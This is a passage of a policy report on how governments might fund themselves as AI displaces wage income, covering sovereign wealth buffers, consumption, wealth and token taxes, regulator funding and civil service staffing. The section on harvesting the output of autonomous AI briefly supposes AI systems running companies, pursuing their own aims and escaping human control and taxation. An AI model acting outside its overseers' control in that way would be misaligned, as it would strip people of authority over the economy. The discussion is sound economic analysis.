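It is important that the assets in an AI-related buffer keep their value when wage tax revenue falls. AI shares would do this well in one case and poorly in another.

| What happens | Wage-tax revenue | AI companies' shares | Shares in companies generally |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI replaces workers and its makers charge high prices | Falls | Rise | Probably rise |
| AI replaces workers but competition pushes its price down to cost | Falls | Fall | Uncertain |
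| AI disappoints investors | Falls only if there is a recession | Fall | Fall for a time |

The second row describes Price and Suresh's competitive case, in which savings on wages lead to lower prices rather than higher profits. A fund concentrated in AI shares would then fail just when the government needed it. A broad fund would do better if companies using AI kept some of their wage savings, although they might lose those to competition too.

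The United States already has a large stake in AI profits through its 21% corporate tax and its taxes on dividends and capital gains, so buying more AI shares would add to a risk it already carries. Countries that import their AI have more reason to buy shares, because they may have no right to tax the foreign supplier's profits. In Bastani and colleagues' estimates, whether a country could tax these profits affected its deficit more than anything else. Even without that right, a country can buy shares in the supplier on the stock market.

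Even so, some of the gains will be out of reach. Dynan and colleagues cite an estimate that privately held firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%, and much of AI's value has built up in companies before they went public. A fund could invest in such companies early, but it would need skilled staff and would suffer some conspicuous losses.

### Withdrawal rules and protection

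Norway has solved most of these problems, under favourable conditions. All of the state's net oil income goes into its sovereign wealth fund, which invests only abroad and owns about 1.5% of the average listed company worldwide. The government may spend the fund's expected real return, now estimated at 3% a year, and somewhat more in a recession. The money goes through the ordinary budget, where proposals for spending it compete with all others. The 3% limit is a political guideline, not a law, and has lasted because the main parties accept it.

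Alaska relies on stronger legal protection. A 1976 constitutional amendment puts at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties into its Permanent Fund, and legislators can't spend the principal without a public vote. They can spend the earnings, but a 2018 law limits the yearly withdrawal to about 5% of the fund's average value over five years. Part of the withdrawal pays for public services, and part goes to almost every resident as a dividend. The dividend gives voters a reason to defend the fund, but it also leaves less money for public services, and politicians have argued over its size almost every year since the governor cut it by about half in 2016.

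Alaska has a second fund for bad years, the Constitutional Budget Reserve. Most withdrawals need a three-quarters majority in both houses. After oil prices collapsed in 2014, legislators drew it down from more than $10 billion to about $2 billion in six years. The reserve gave Alaska time to adjust, as intended, but the state did not adopt a broad new tax in that time. Instead, it turned to the Permanent Fund's earnings. It had abolished its income tax in 1980, when oil money was plentiful. Alaska's experience is a warning for AI funds in particular, because a government that lives comfortably on investment income may let its ability to tax decay.

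Bad management can also deplete funds. Nauru, a Pacific island with about 10,000 people, saved part of its phosphate income in a trust that held more than A$1 billion around 1990. Its governments borrowed heavily and put money into hotels, office towers and an unsuccessful London musical. By the early 2000s, most of the trust and most of the phosphate were gone.

Ireland's case is more ambiguous. From 2001 it put 1% of national income a year into a pension reserve, the same rate as in the example above, and the law forbade withdrawals before 2025. During the financial crisis the government changed the law and used about €20 billion from the reserve to rescue two banks. One could see this as a raid on the fund or as the kind of emergency use for which countries save. Either way, the ban lasted only until the first severe crisis. A ban that nobody could lift would be no better, since a buffer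 has to be available in an emergency. Allowing early withdrawals only with a large majority and a published plan for refilling the fund seems a reasonable compromise.

Shares are harder to protect from political direction than cash because they carry votes. Dynan and colleagues note that people who favour industrial policy want an active fund, while those who fear self-dealing or want the highest return prefer a passive one, and that the rules protecting a passive fund might erode over time. The Nation (2026) sees active ownership as an advantage and points out that the Trump administration forced US Steel to reopen a plant in Illinois within months of gaining partial control over the company. Reopening the plant may have been good for the steelworkers, but a fund that has to keep plants open can't also promise the finance ministry the best return.

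### American proposals

In February 2025, President Trump gave officials 90 days to plan a national sovereign wealth fund, including its funding and governance, according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. The following year, AI companies became the main candidates for public ownership. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) lists several proposals, including Senator Mark Kelly's AI Horizon Fund, in which technology companies would pay for support for workers, infrastructure and environmental measures.

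The most detailed proposal is Senator Bernie Sanders's American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act of June 2026. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) describes a one-time tax, payable in stock, that would give the public half of every AI company with annual sales above $200 million. Companies with other lines of business would have to separate them from their AI business. The fund couldn't sell its shares or bail out AI companies, and it could pay out 5% of its average market value each year. The president would nominate, and the Senate would confirm, a seven-member commission to vote the shares.

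Bernie Sanders's Senate office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that a 5% dividend would give everyone in America more than $1,000 a year. The arithmetic is right, since 5% of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about 1.1% of GDP, but it's less certain that the fund would have that much cash to pay out. Because it couldn't sell shares, the companies would have to pay dividends of 5% of their market value, and Sanders acknowledges that many AI firms aren't profitable. If they paid 1%, which is closer to what large American companies pay now, each person would get about $200 a year.

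If share prices fell, the public would suffer half of the loss because it would own half of the shares, and any programme that depended on the payout would have to shrink. The Senate office says that the companies would bear the losses and the government would not, but this is true only in the sense that the Treasury would lose no money that it had put in. A payout to households also would not keep the tax office or the courts running. The government would have a buffer only if it kept part of the income, as in Syed and colleagues' design, where one of four parts of the payout supports health care, pensions and municipal services that payroll taxes used to fund.

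Sanders's commission would also use its votes to block decisions that hurt the public, such as ones that could cause widespread job losses. This may be a good way to control AI, but it conflicts with saving, because blocking a profitable product lowers the value of the fund. The Cato Institute (2026) objects that the bill would give Democrats the control over company boards that they have long wanted, using a method that Trump's own deals made respectable. Investors would also have to believe that a tax of this size would happen only once. If they expected another, they would put less money into any American company that might have to pay it.

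Roll Call judged the bill unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, Sanders will have to reintroduce it. Faivre and Cen point out that Congress can pass tax bills with a simple majority through budget reconciliation. The tax might qualify, but the rules on voting shares and splitting up companies probably would not, because reconciliation excludes measures whose effect on the budget is incidental.

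The policy ideas in OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) include a gentler option, a Public Wealth Fund with a stake for every citizen. According to The Decoder, the fund would buy diversified, long-term assets in AI companies and the wider economy. That is a better portfolio for a buffer than Sanders's, but the paper does not specify where the money would come from. Futurism quotes its recommendation that policymakers and AI companies work out together how "to best seed the fund".

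One answer emerged in July 2026, when the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the American government 5% of the company. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company* values the stake at $42.6 billion and reports that OpenAI CEO Sam Altman wants every leading American AI developer to contribute the same share to a fund like Alaska's. If the fund paid out 3% a year, OpenAI's contribution would provide each American with less than $4 a year. If all the companies in Sanders's estimate gave 5%, the fund would have about $700 billion, or 2% of GDP. That could cover the gap in the sizing example for the first year and half of the gap for the second.

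OpenAI and the Trump administration had been discussing a government stake for more than a year without agreeing on terms when The Decoder published *OpenAI and the Trump administration are negotiating a government stake*. Trump likes the idea of public stakes and has called such a partnership "a beautiful thing" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). Progressives have begun to plan how they would use the government's holdings in private companies, with the 2028 election in mind (Mueller, 2026, *Trump turned the government into an investor. Democrats have shopping plans, too*). Some form of public shareholding therefore has support in both parties, but they disagree on its purpose.

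A government that owns part of an AI company also has to regulate it. The 5% proposal became public days after Washington delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 model, and Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) notes that a stake would give the government a financial interest in such decisions. Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, fears that the government would never let the companies fail. Sanders's ban on bailouts covers only the fund's own money, so Congress could still use the budget to rescue them. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that Anthropic and OpenAI are drawn to the idea partly for this protection, and may want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own weak profits. If so, the public would be insuring the companies, although the fund was meant to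 protect the public.

A stake of 5% in a diversified fund with no votes would reduce these conflicts considerably. It would also raise much less money.

### Whether to save the money at all

Futurism objects that OpenAI's fund would tie the public's welfare to the booms and busts of the technology industry when the government could expand unemployment insurance instead. Fortune (2026) adds that owning AI shares would not necessarily make the companies pay for the disruption they cause. Both objections apply mainly to funds that hold AI shares. A broader objection is that if AI makes future citizens much richer, saving now in any kind of buffer takes money from poorer people to give it to richer ones. Dynan and colleagues find no clear answer to how much an ideal planner would save. The planner might save less, so that people alive today share in the coming growth, or more, because investments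 will earn more.

When deciding whether to build a fiscal buffer, future average income matters less than whether the government can tax it. Future citizens could be twice as rich while their government struggled to tax them, and the buffer is for that case. If the government could tax them easily, it would not have needed the buffer, but it would still have the money.

Paying down existing debt is a stronger alternative use of the money. It earns a certain return equal to the interest rate, needs no investment staff and creates no conflict with regulators. For a heavily indebted government it is probably the best first buffer, especially since the Romers found that policymakers with high debt hold back even when they could borrow. A fund is better for a country with low debt, a temporary windfall, or no other claim on foreign AI profits.

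Strengthening the tax authority also requires money that could go into a fund, and it may deserve to come first. When the Carnegie Endowment (2025) examined the plan for an American fund, the same administration was planning to cut the tax authority's workforce of 100,000 by as much as half and had fired many of the inspectors general who look for fraud and waste in government. A fund set up under these conditions would have weaker supervision and less tax revenue to draw on. At a margin of two percentage points, a fund would need to hold 50% of GDP to match a reform that lets the tax authority collect another 1% of GDP every year.

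## Changing what is taxed before wage income falls

Savings give a government time to change what it taxes, but it can start before any income moves from workers to owners of capital, by bringing the tax rates on labour and capital income closer together. In the earlier example, a country taxes labour income at 40% and capital income at 20%, and labour's share of income is 60%. If it cuts the labour rate to 30% and replaces the lost revenue, 6% of national income, with a tax of about 8.8% on private consumption, total revenue stays at 32% of national income. But if the labour share then falls to 55%, revenue drops by half a percentage point instead of a full point.

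Shifting taxes from wages to consumption is easier while most people still earn wages. When Australia introduced a 10% goods and services tax in 2000, it also cut income tax that year, so workers got back some of what they paid in the new tax. A lower income tax doesn't help people who have already lost their jobs. A government that waits has to compensate them through benefits, which use up part of the new revenue.

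### Weak points in today's taxes

Part of the gap between taxes on labour and capital comes from tax breaks that legislators could repeal. Ramzanali (2026) reports in *34 Ways to Tax AI* that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia received $75 billion in US federal tax breaks in 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pay no federal corporate income tax because they make no profit.

American companies can often deduct the whole cost of new equipment at once, which by itself reduces the tax on an ordinary return to roughly zero. If they borrowed the money, they can usually deduct the interest too. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, point out that together the deductions can push the effective tax rate below zero, so the government subsidises the investment. Brookings' *The tax code already has an AI policy* warns that this encourages companies to build AI data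 centres with debt and increases financial risk. The tax scholar Bret Bogenschneider has suggested phasing out the interest deduction for companies that borrow to invest in AI or robots, according to Transformer.

Repealing these breaks would help, but $75 billion is only about 0.2% of American GDP, and companies will pay some of it later anyway. In *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here*, Gordon and Patel object that legislators are choosing between AI taxes before deciding what the taxes are for. According to a summary in Observatorio Global UDLAP's *AI tax debate misses*, they would rather strengthen taxes on capital income in general than single out AI.

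Britain has a similar weakness. The National's *Tax on AI tokens could fill UK fiscal slump* (2026) describes a report by Oxford professor Ben Ansell for the Institute for Public Policy Research, a think tank that considers the British tax system too favourable to age and wealth. For example, workers pay national insurance on their wages, but pensioners do not pay it on their pensions, and most landlords do not pay it on their rental income. Ansell argues that an ageing population makes reform increasingly unavoidable, so much of the case for reform does not depend on AI.

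### Why consumption taxes come first

Korinek and Lockwood divide the transition into two stages. In the first, AI does a growing share of the work, but people still do most of the consuming. Taxes on wages then run into a ceiling. If L is the labour share and ε measures how strongly working hours respond to after-tax pay, the most a government can raise from wages, as a share of output, is

L / (1 + εL)

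A higher tax rate takes more of each wage, but people work less. Revenue peaks at a rate of 1/(1 + εL), where L is labour's share of output and ε is the elasticity of work with respect to the share of wages people keep after tax. If ε is 0.5 and the labour share is 60%, revenue at the peak is 46% of output. If the labour share is 30%, it is 26%, and the government would have to tax wages at 87% to raise that much. All American taxes together currently raise about 25% of GDP.

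People pay a consumption tax when they spend their wages, but also when they spend profits or old savings. Korinek and Lockwood show that a constant consumption tax at rate c has the same effect as a tax of c/(1 + c) on wages plus a one-time tax at the same rate on existing wealth. With a 25% consumption tax, someone who spends €100 gets goods worth €80 and pays €20 in tax, whether the money came from a salary or an inheritance.

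A consumption tax, unlike a tax on capital income, does not penalise people for waiting to spend. Savings of €100 that earn 5% a year grow to €432 in 30 years. A 20% tax on the yearly return reduces this to €324, a loss of 25%, compared with 9% over 10 years. Korinek and Lockwood would therefore tax ordinary capital income in the first stage only where evasion or administrative costs limit the consumption tax. They make an exception for AI rent, the return above what companies would have needed to invest. Taxing this rent should not discourage investment, although tax offices struggle to distinguish it from the reward for taking a risk.

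Consumption taxes fall hardest on poor households, which spend most of their income, so a government that relies on them has to pay larger benefits or tax high spending at higher rates. A sudden increase also hurts pensioners living on savings that have already been taxed. Replacing every American tax with a consumption tax would require a rate of about 37.5%.

Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, considers a shift towards taxing consumption less radical than Korinek and Lockwood do, because most rich countries already have a value-added tax (VAT). Weinzierl worries more about displaced workers. Muresianu, in *When Taxing AI, Don't Reinvent the Wheel*, opposes taxes designed for extreme AI scenarios but thinks a shift towards consumption is justified in any scenario. People with very different expectations of AI thus recommend starting with this shift.

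### Harvesting the output of autonomous AI

In Korinek and Lockwood's second stage, AI systems run companies themselves and reinvest nearly everything in data centres and power plants. Little of the output reaches human consumers, so a consumption tax misses most of it. The government has to tax the AI's capital directly, and Korinek and Lockwood compare its choice to harvesting a growing tree.

In their model, an AI entity owns all the capital and spends part of each year's resources on its own aims, which the government cannot tax. The government takes a share τ of the rest for people to live on, and the AI reinvests what remains. A larger harvest gives people more now but slows the growth of every later harvest. Under a standard assumption about how people value extra consumption, the best rate is

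τ = 1 − β

where β is the weight people give to next year's well-being relative to this year's. If β is 0.96, the tax is 4%. The AI's productivity and aims do not affect the result.

Suppose the AI has 100 of capital, which grows to 120 after its own spending. A 4% tax gives people 4.8 in the first year and lets the capital grow by about 15% a year. A 15% tax gives them 18 but cuts growth to 2%. The lower tax pays more each year from the twelfth year on. The 4% applies to the whole stock of 120, so it takes 24% of the year's gain of 20. If people are less willing to delay consumption for a richer future, Korinek and Lockwood's formula gives a rate of about 11% instead.

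The model assumes that people can still tax the AI, which is doubtful in such an extreme scenario. Weinzierl asks why AI systems beyond human control would allow themselves to be taxed. If people stay in control, governments could extend their existing taxes on dividends and corporate profits. For now, the second stage is mainly a reason to keep the corporate tax working, since Korinek and Lockwood see that tax as a possible foundation for the harvest tax.

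### Countries that own AI and countries that import it

The best tax also depends on where AI's owners live. Wossnig examines this by simulating an economy in which robots do routine work and AI does cognitive work. Robots are physical and earn an ordinary return. The owner of the AI model charges a licence fee above the cost of running it, which comes to about 13% of the economy's output.

If the owner lives in the country, the fee stays there but increases inequality. The Gini coefficient for wealth, which runs from 0 (perfect equality) to 1, is about 0.60, compared with 0.54 when the owner is foreign. The government can tax the money through taxes on capital gains, dividends and wealth, and a 5% wealth tax removes most of the difference. In a simpler version of the model, a 2% wealth tax reduces the Gini from 0.63 to 0.15, and higher rates do not reduce it further. Such a large drop is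 hard to believe. The government in Wossnig's model takes over shares at book value without affecting their price, and Wossnig treats the result as an upper bound.

If the owner lives abroad, the fee leaves the country as a deductible business cost, so the corporate tax raises little from it. A domestic wealth tax does not apply to the owner either. The table shows what other taxes achieve.

| Policy in the importing country | Revenue, % of output | Share of the country's capital in foreign hands |
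|---|---|---|
| No tax on automation | 0 | 69% |
| 15% tax on income from robots | 1.5 | 64% |
| 10% levy on AI revenue earned in the country | 3.7 | 51% |
| 30% tax on licence fees leaving, paid out to residents | 4.0 | 40% |
| Robot tax and AI revenue levy together | 5.2 | 48% |

Foreign ownership grows because the AI's owner uses the fees to buy domestic companies. The 69% figure is the top of a range because the basic model has no trade in goods. If the owner spent all the fees on the country's exports instead, foreign ownership would fall to zero, but output would be roughly 25% to 30% lower because less money would go into domestic investment.

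The taxes look less attractive if the owner supplies less AI as the tax rises. Output then ends up about 22% lower than without the tax. Revenue is 5% to 25% lower than if the owner did not react, though it keeps rising as the levy goes up to 40%. Wossnig concludes that the levy is costly but not self-defeating. That seems too favourable, because the revenue levy and the licence-fee tax together raise at most 7.6% of output, and a country that lost 22% of its output to collect them would probably be worse off. Wossnig regards the size of this loss as illustrative because the model magnifies small losses over time. A finance ministry would need a better estimate before choosing a high rate.

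The owner can also book the fees in a low-tax country. The two taxes then raise 5.3% of output instead of 7.6%, and foreign ownership rises from 34% to 48%. An importing country therefore needs auditors who can challenge how multinationals price payments between their own subsidiaries. Moving the servers abroad makes no difference, because the levy depends on where the customers are.

The tax also works only if other governments tolerate it. Tax treaties commonly cap taxes on outgoing licence fees at rates from the low single digits to the mid-teens, well below Wossnig's 30%. The United States treats digital revenue taxes as discrimination against its companies and has threatened tariffs in response. Canada has repealed its digital revenue tax, and India has dropped a similar levy. An importing country could instead support free, open AI models to push licence fees down through competition.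 That would keep ownership in the country without provoking tariffs, but would leave nothing to tax.

These results depend on Wossnig's assumption that the AI rent will be large and lasting. Competition could keep the rent small, or owners with more pricing power could double it to a quarter of output. The model leaves out recessions and lobbying. But the levy on AI revenue reached more of the rent than the robot tax did at every size Wossnig tested, so this ranking is more reliable than the individual figures.

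### Token taxes

AI companies often charge by the token, a short piece of text that a model reads or writes. Irwin and colleagues propose a percentage surcharge on these bills, so a 10% tax would add 10 cents to a $1 charge. The cloud company that runs the model would check the reported number of tokens from outside. If that failed, it would apply a standard rate based on average use, and as a last resort it would audit the model with access to its internal workings. The revenue would go to the country where customers use the AI, so countries without data centres would benefit too. Ansell wants Britain to promote an international version.

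Many critics doubt that it is sensible to tax tokens. Economist Douglas Holtz-Eakin, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive*, expects existing taxes on income and consumption to be sufficient. Dave Friedman, whose objections Wossnig summarises, points out that AI companies decide how to divide text into tokens and could reduce the count without doing less work. Friedman adds that the price per token has fallen about two-hundredfold a year. If a price of $10 per million tokens fell that much, to $0.05, a fixed tax of $1 per million tokens would rise from 10% of the price to 2,000%.

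A percentage surcharge avoids both problems, but only because it is a sales tax. The tax office would need the invoices, and the number of tokens would hardly matter. A company that runs an open model on its own computers has no invoice for tokens, which Irwin and colleagues list among their unsolved problems. *Rethinking taxation for the age of AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects more broadly that AI could become cheap while the profits go to companies with valuable data, and a token tax would miss those profits.

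Irwin and colleagues would also exempt businesses from the token tax, although business use replaces most workers. Korinek and Lockwood support the exemption in *The future of tax policy* (2026) because a tax on business use would build up along the supply chain. A parts maker would pass the tax on to a car maker, which would pay it again on its own AI use. VAT avoids this by refunding businesses and taxing the final sale. In a country with VAT, a token tax limited to consumers would therefore add little except a higher rate on AI. The United States has no VAT, so it would gain more from the tax.

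Taxes on AI would raise modest sums at first. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has suggested a 3% levy on revenue from AI models. For that levy to raise 1% of American GDP, AI companies would need taxable sales of $10.7 trillion, equal to a third of GDP. With a 10% token tax, they would need sales of $3.2 trillion.

### Comparing the candidates

The times in the table are rough estimates based on comparable reforms.

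| Tax | What it reaches | How people and companies avoid it | Time to introduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption | Spending from wages, profits and savings, but not reinvested profits | Unreported sales, shopping abroad | Months to raise an existing rate, two years or more for a new tax |
| Capital income | Profits, dividends and capital gains | Deductions, shifting profits abroad, delaying the sale of assets | About a year for a new rate, much longer for an international agreement |
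| Wealth | Residents' accumulated gains, including shares in AI companies | Low valuations, trusts, emigration | Several years if the tax office has no asset records |
| Digital revenue | Sales to local customers, even by foreign companies | Booking sales elsewhere, relabelling services | One to two years, plus any trade dispute |
| Outgoing licence fees | AI rent on its way abroad | Routing payments through countries with favourable treaties | About a year for the law, many years to change treaties |
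| Tokens | Purchases of AI services | Running open models, bundling AI with other products | Probably two years or more |
| Computing power | Chips and data centres | Building in another country | One to two years |

Korinek and Lockwood advise against taxing computing power in the first stage because it would discourage investment. Such a tax may still suit a local government that wants data centres to pay for the electricity networks and water they use, but its purpose would not be to replace wage taxes.

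### What is already in force, and what an early start gains

Most taxes aimed specifically at AI were still proposals in late 2026. US Senator Ron Wyden has proposed an excise tax on data centres. Thomson Reuters' *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* describes a bill by Representative Greg Casar that would tax certain uses of AI, especially those that lead to job cuts, and spend the money on displaced workers.

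Governments already tax AI, but mostly through general taxes. European countries charge VAT on chatbot subscriptions, including those from American companies. Maryland has applied a 3% sales tax to data and information technology services since July 2025. Britain's 2% digital services tax, in force since 2020, covers search engines, social media and online marketplaces. It raised about £800 million in 2024/25, or 0.03% of GDP, less than a hundredth of what the AI levy raises in Wossnig's model. In January 2026 the United States introduced a 25% tariff on some advanced AI chips. This is closer to a true AI tax, but it exempts chips for domestic data centres.

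Many American states exempt data centres from ordinary taxes. Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of them, gave up about $928 million in sales tax on their equipment in the 2023 financial year. Its legislators have debated ending the exemption. Doing so would remove a subsidy rather than create a tax on AI, but the tax office could collect the money with its existing staff and forms.

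New taxes take longer to introduce. Britain announced its digital services tax in October 2018 and began charging it in April 2020. After years of negotiation, more than 130 countries agreed in October 2021 on a 15% minimum tax for large multinationals, and the first of them applied it in 2024. Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI* proposes adding a higher minimum for the most profitable digital companies to that agreement. This would require further negotiation.

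A sensible order would therefore start with changes to tax breaks and the shift from taxing wages to taxing consumption, which are useful even if AI changes little. At the same time, the government could begin the slowest work, such as changing treaties and recording who owns valuable assets. A country that imports its AI could also introduce a revenue levy at 1% or 2%. This would raise little, but the tax office would learn who the sellers are and how they book their sales, and legislators could raise the rate later without building a new system. Direct taxes on AI capital can wait. The government will need a smaller fiscal buffer if the other taxes are ready sooner.

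### Using AI taxes to pay for AI oversight

A government could reserve part of an AI tax for the agencies that oversee AI. Their budgets would then grow with the industry, and they could plan several years ahead without asking legislators for money each year. The European Union similarly charges the largest online platforms for their own supervision, with a fee of up to 0.05% of their worldwide annual profit. Platforms that make a loss pay nothing, however many users they have. A fee designed this way would currently miss most of the leading AI labs, so a levy on sales would work better.

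A regulator funded by the companies it watches risks becoming dependent on them. The US Office of Thrift Supervision, which oversaw savings banks, was funded by fees from those banks, which could switch to another regulator. Washington Mutual alone supplied 12% to 15% of its revenue. The office identified serious problems with the bank's mortgage lending for years but did little to stop them. Washington Mutual failed in 2008, and Congress voted to abolish the office two years later.

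An AI regulator could be even more dependent, because the industry has so few large companies. If five of them paid equal shares, taking one company's products off the market would cost the regulator a fifth of its budget. The government can reduce this conflict of interest by paying the levy into the general budget and setting the regulator's funding several years ahead, according to its workload. Legislators could still divert the money, so the regulator should also hold a reserve. With a year's spending saved, it could ban a product without dismissing staff.

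## Investing in the civil service

A levy on AI companies raises little if the tax office has nobody who can challenge their accounts, and a regulator with a year's money in reserve still needs staff who understand what it regulates. These people take years to train, so a government has to know where it will run short and start hiring before it does.

### A staffing audit

An agency can find this out by recording a few facts about each of its functions. The invented figures below are for an agency that collects taxes and pays benefits.

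| Function | Experts needed | Experts employed | Could retire within five years | Private pay for similar work | Months to hire and train | What only a supplier can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditing multinationals | 40 | 50 | 15 | Twice as high | 40 | Nothing |
| Running the payment system | 12 | 14 | 7 | 1.5 times as high | 18 | Change the core software |
| Deciding benefit appeals | 200 | 210 | 40 | About the same | 24 | Nothing |
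| Testing AI systems | 10 | 3 | 0 | Three to five times as high | 9 | Inspect a model's internal workings |

The AI team has the most visible shortage, but the team that audits multinationals may be in more trouble. It has 50 experts and needs 40. If 10% of them leave each year and nobody replaces them, the team will fall below 40 in a little over two years. Someone who applies today won't be ready for 40 months, and by then about 35 auditors will be left. To avoid the shortage, the agency should have started recruiting more than a year ago, when it seemed to have plenty of staff.

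Half the people who run the payment system could retire within five years, and only the supplier can change its core software. Without those people, the agency couldn't tell whether the supplier was charging a fair price for a change or whether the change worked. Losing these seven employees could do more damage than losing forty who decide appeals.

American federal agencies took about 100 days on average to hire someone in 2023. Faster hiring would help, but it would cut only a month or two from the auditors' 40-month wait, so keeping experienced staff matters more for jobs like theirs.

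### Pay, turnover and management

The best evidence on pay comes from a 2011 recruitment drive in Mexico, described in J-PAL's *The Role of Financial Incentives in Recruiting Public Sector Employees*. The government wanted to hire 350 community development agents for some of the country's poorest and most violent areas. It advertised the job at 5,000 pesos a month in 65 randomly chosen places and at 3,750 pesos in 41 others, and Ernesto Dal Bó, Frederico Finan and Martín Rossi studied the results.

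The higher wage attracted abler applicants, who scored 0.19 standard deviations higher on an IQ test and had earned 22% more in their previous jobs. They were also slightly more motivated by public service, which somewhat eases the concern that good pay attracts people who care only about money. About 58% of those offered the higher wage took the job, compared with 43% of those offered the lower one. Candidates offered the lower wage were less likely to accept a job far from home, but distance made almost no difference to those offered the higher wage.

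Dal Bó and colleagues did not examine how well the recruits did their jobs, but they estimated in *Strengthening State Capabilities* that a 1% higher wage brings in about 2% more staff. Suppose an agency employs 100 people at a wage of 100 and raises the wage to 101 for everyone. It can then employ 102 people, and its wage bill rises from 10,000 to 10,302. Each of the two extra employees adds 151 to the bill, about 50% more than the wage, because the other hundred also got a raise. An agency that needs a few scarce specialists can save a lot of money by raising only their pay.

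Staff turnover seems to matter at least as much as recruitment. The Pendleton Act of 1883 introduced competitive exams for some American federal jobs, which politicians had until then given to their supporters. Aneja and Xu (2023), in *Strengthening State Capacity*, followed post offices in 2,319 cities from 1875 to 1905, as the reform spread to nearly 600 of them. Delivery errors fell by 15% to 20% in the reformed offices, and each carrier handled more mail. Using data on workers' backgrounds, Aneja and Xu found that the exams hardly changed the kind of people hired. The offices improved because clerks and carriers no longer lost their jobs after elections, and the gains were largest in election years.

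The same law did less for the customs service, which then collected more than half of federal revenue. *Civil Service Exams and Organizational Performance* (Moreira and Pérez, 2024) found better-qualified recruits and 27% lower turnover over two years, but no significant increase in revenue per dollar spent. One reason may be that the law exempted low-paid jobs and the heads of the customs districts. Politicians could still fill the low-paid jobs as they liked, and the share of staff in them nearly doubled. The district heads also remained political appointees, and the paper shows that they affected results.

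The two findings may not conflict. The customs estimate is imprecise because there were far fewer customs districts than post offices, and Aneja and Xu point out that their own result lies within its margin of error. The studies also measure different outcomes. A clerk who knows the local streets will misdeliver fewer letters, whereas customs revenue depends on how much people import.

More recent evidence comes from Brazil, where mayors appoint about 60% of the headmasters in municipal schools. *Political Turnover, Bureaucratic Turnover, and the Quality of Public Services* (Akhtari, Moreira and Trucco, 2022) compares towns where the ruling party narrowly lost an election with towns where it narrowly won. Since chance largely decides such close results, the towns should otherwise be similar. A year after a change of party, the share of headmasters who were new to their school was 28 percentage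 points higher, and the share of new teachers 11 points higher. Pupils' test scores were 0.05 to 0.08 standard deviations lower, a difference that Akhtari and colleagues put at about a third of the effect of a successful education reform. Schools outside the mayor's control in the same towns showed no change.

A replication, *Political Turnover Negatively Affects the Quality of Public Services* (2023), confirmed the Brazilian results but found no effect on test scores in Chile. A change of party therefore does not always damage public services, and the harm probably depends on how many staff the incoming party can replace.

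Lower turnover could give a government much more time. The tax office in the earlier example had 1,000 auditors, needed 600 and lost 4% a year even after hiring. Suppose 9% leave each year and it hires new auditors equal to 5% of its staff. If it reduced departures by 27%, as in the customs service, its net loss would be about 1.6% a year, and the number of auditors would take more than 30 years to fall below 600, instead of 12.5. A modern tax office probably couldn't match that reduction, since few of its auditors leave because of elections. It could offer them better pay or more interesting work instead.

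Individual officials also differ widely in how well they do the same job. In *Individuals and Organizations as Sources of State Effectiveness*, Best, Hjort and Szakonyi (2023) analysed 16 million Russian public purchases from 2011 to 2016. Officials and the organisations they bought for together accounted for 39% of the variation in prices for nearly identical goods, and each accounted for about half of that share. Best and colleagues could separate the two effects because many officials bought for several organisations and many organisations used several officials. If the worst quarter of buyers performed as well as those at the 75th percentile, Russia would save about 12% of its procurement spending, or $10 billion a year.

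Best and colleagues show that a policy's results depend on who carries it out, though they do not show how to make a bad purchasing official better. Russia reduced what it paid winning bidders by 15% if their goods were foreign. This rule lowered prices by 12% when the least effective quarter of officials ran the purchase, but by only 0.7% when the most effective quarter did. Ineffective officials had been attracting few bidders, and the rule encouraged local companies to compete. A finance ministry should likewise choose an AI tax that suits the staff it has. A crude levy on sales may raise more than a well-designed tax on AI rent that the ministry's auditors can't administer.

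### Job protection and the power to dismiss

The Pendleton studies are better evidence for open hiring than for the lengthy appeals that protect many officials today. The original law did not give employees tenure. Politicians could still dismiss them, but had much less reason to do so once they could no longer give the vacant job to a supporter.

Elected leaders have a legitimate reason to want more control over civil servants. Voters choose a government to carry out its policies, and officials who obstruct them or do poor work also weaken state capacity. Xu, interviewed for the American Economic Association's *Building better bureaucracy* (2024), calls the power to hire and fire "a double-edged sword" because politicians can also abuse it for private political gain.

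The United States has recently moved towards making civil servants easier to dismiss. President Trump created a category called Schedule F in October 2020 for career officials who influence policy, President Biden abolished it three months later, and Trump restored it in January 2025 as Schedule Policy/Career. The government's personnel office issued the final rule in February 2026 and expected the category to cover about 50,000 posts, or 2% of the federal workforce. Officials in these posts can no longer appeal a dismissal to an independent board. The rule forbids dismissals based on political loyalty, and agencies must still fill the posts through merit-based hiring.

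If agencies follow the hiring rules, a new president gains little by dismissing a competent official, because the successor won't owe the job to the president. But a president may want to remove someone for giving unwelcome advice, and officials who know this may keep quiet. A tax official might not report that a favoured AI company owes billions, or a safety tester might not report that its new model is dangerous. The federal government has also lost many experienced staff since 2025, so each further departure does more harm.

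A government could make it easier to dismiss people for poor work without letting politicians fire and replace staff at will. For example, it could require an independent panel to rule on each dismissal within 60 days and have people outside the minister's office choose the replacement. This combination would keep the part of the Pendleton reform that seems to have worked and avoid disputes that last for years, but no study cited here has tested it.

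### Hiring scarce technical staff

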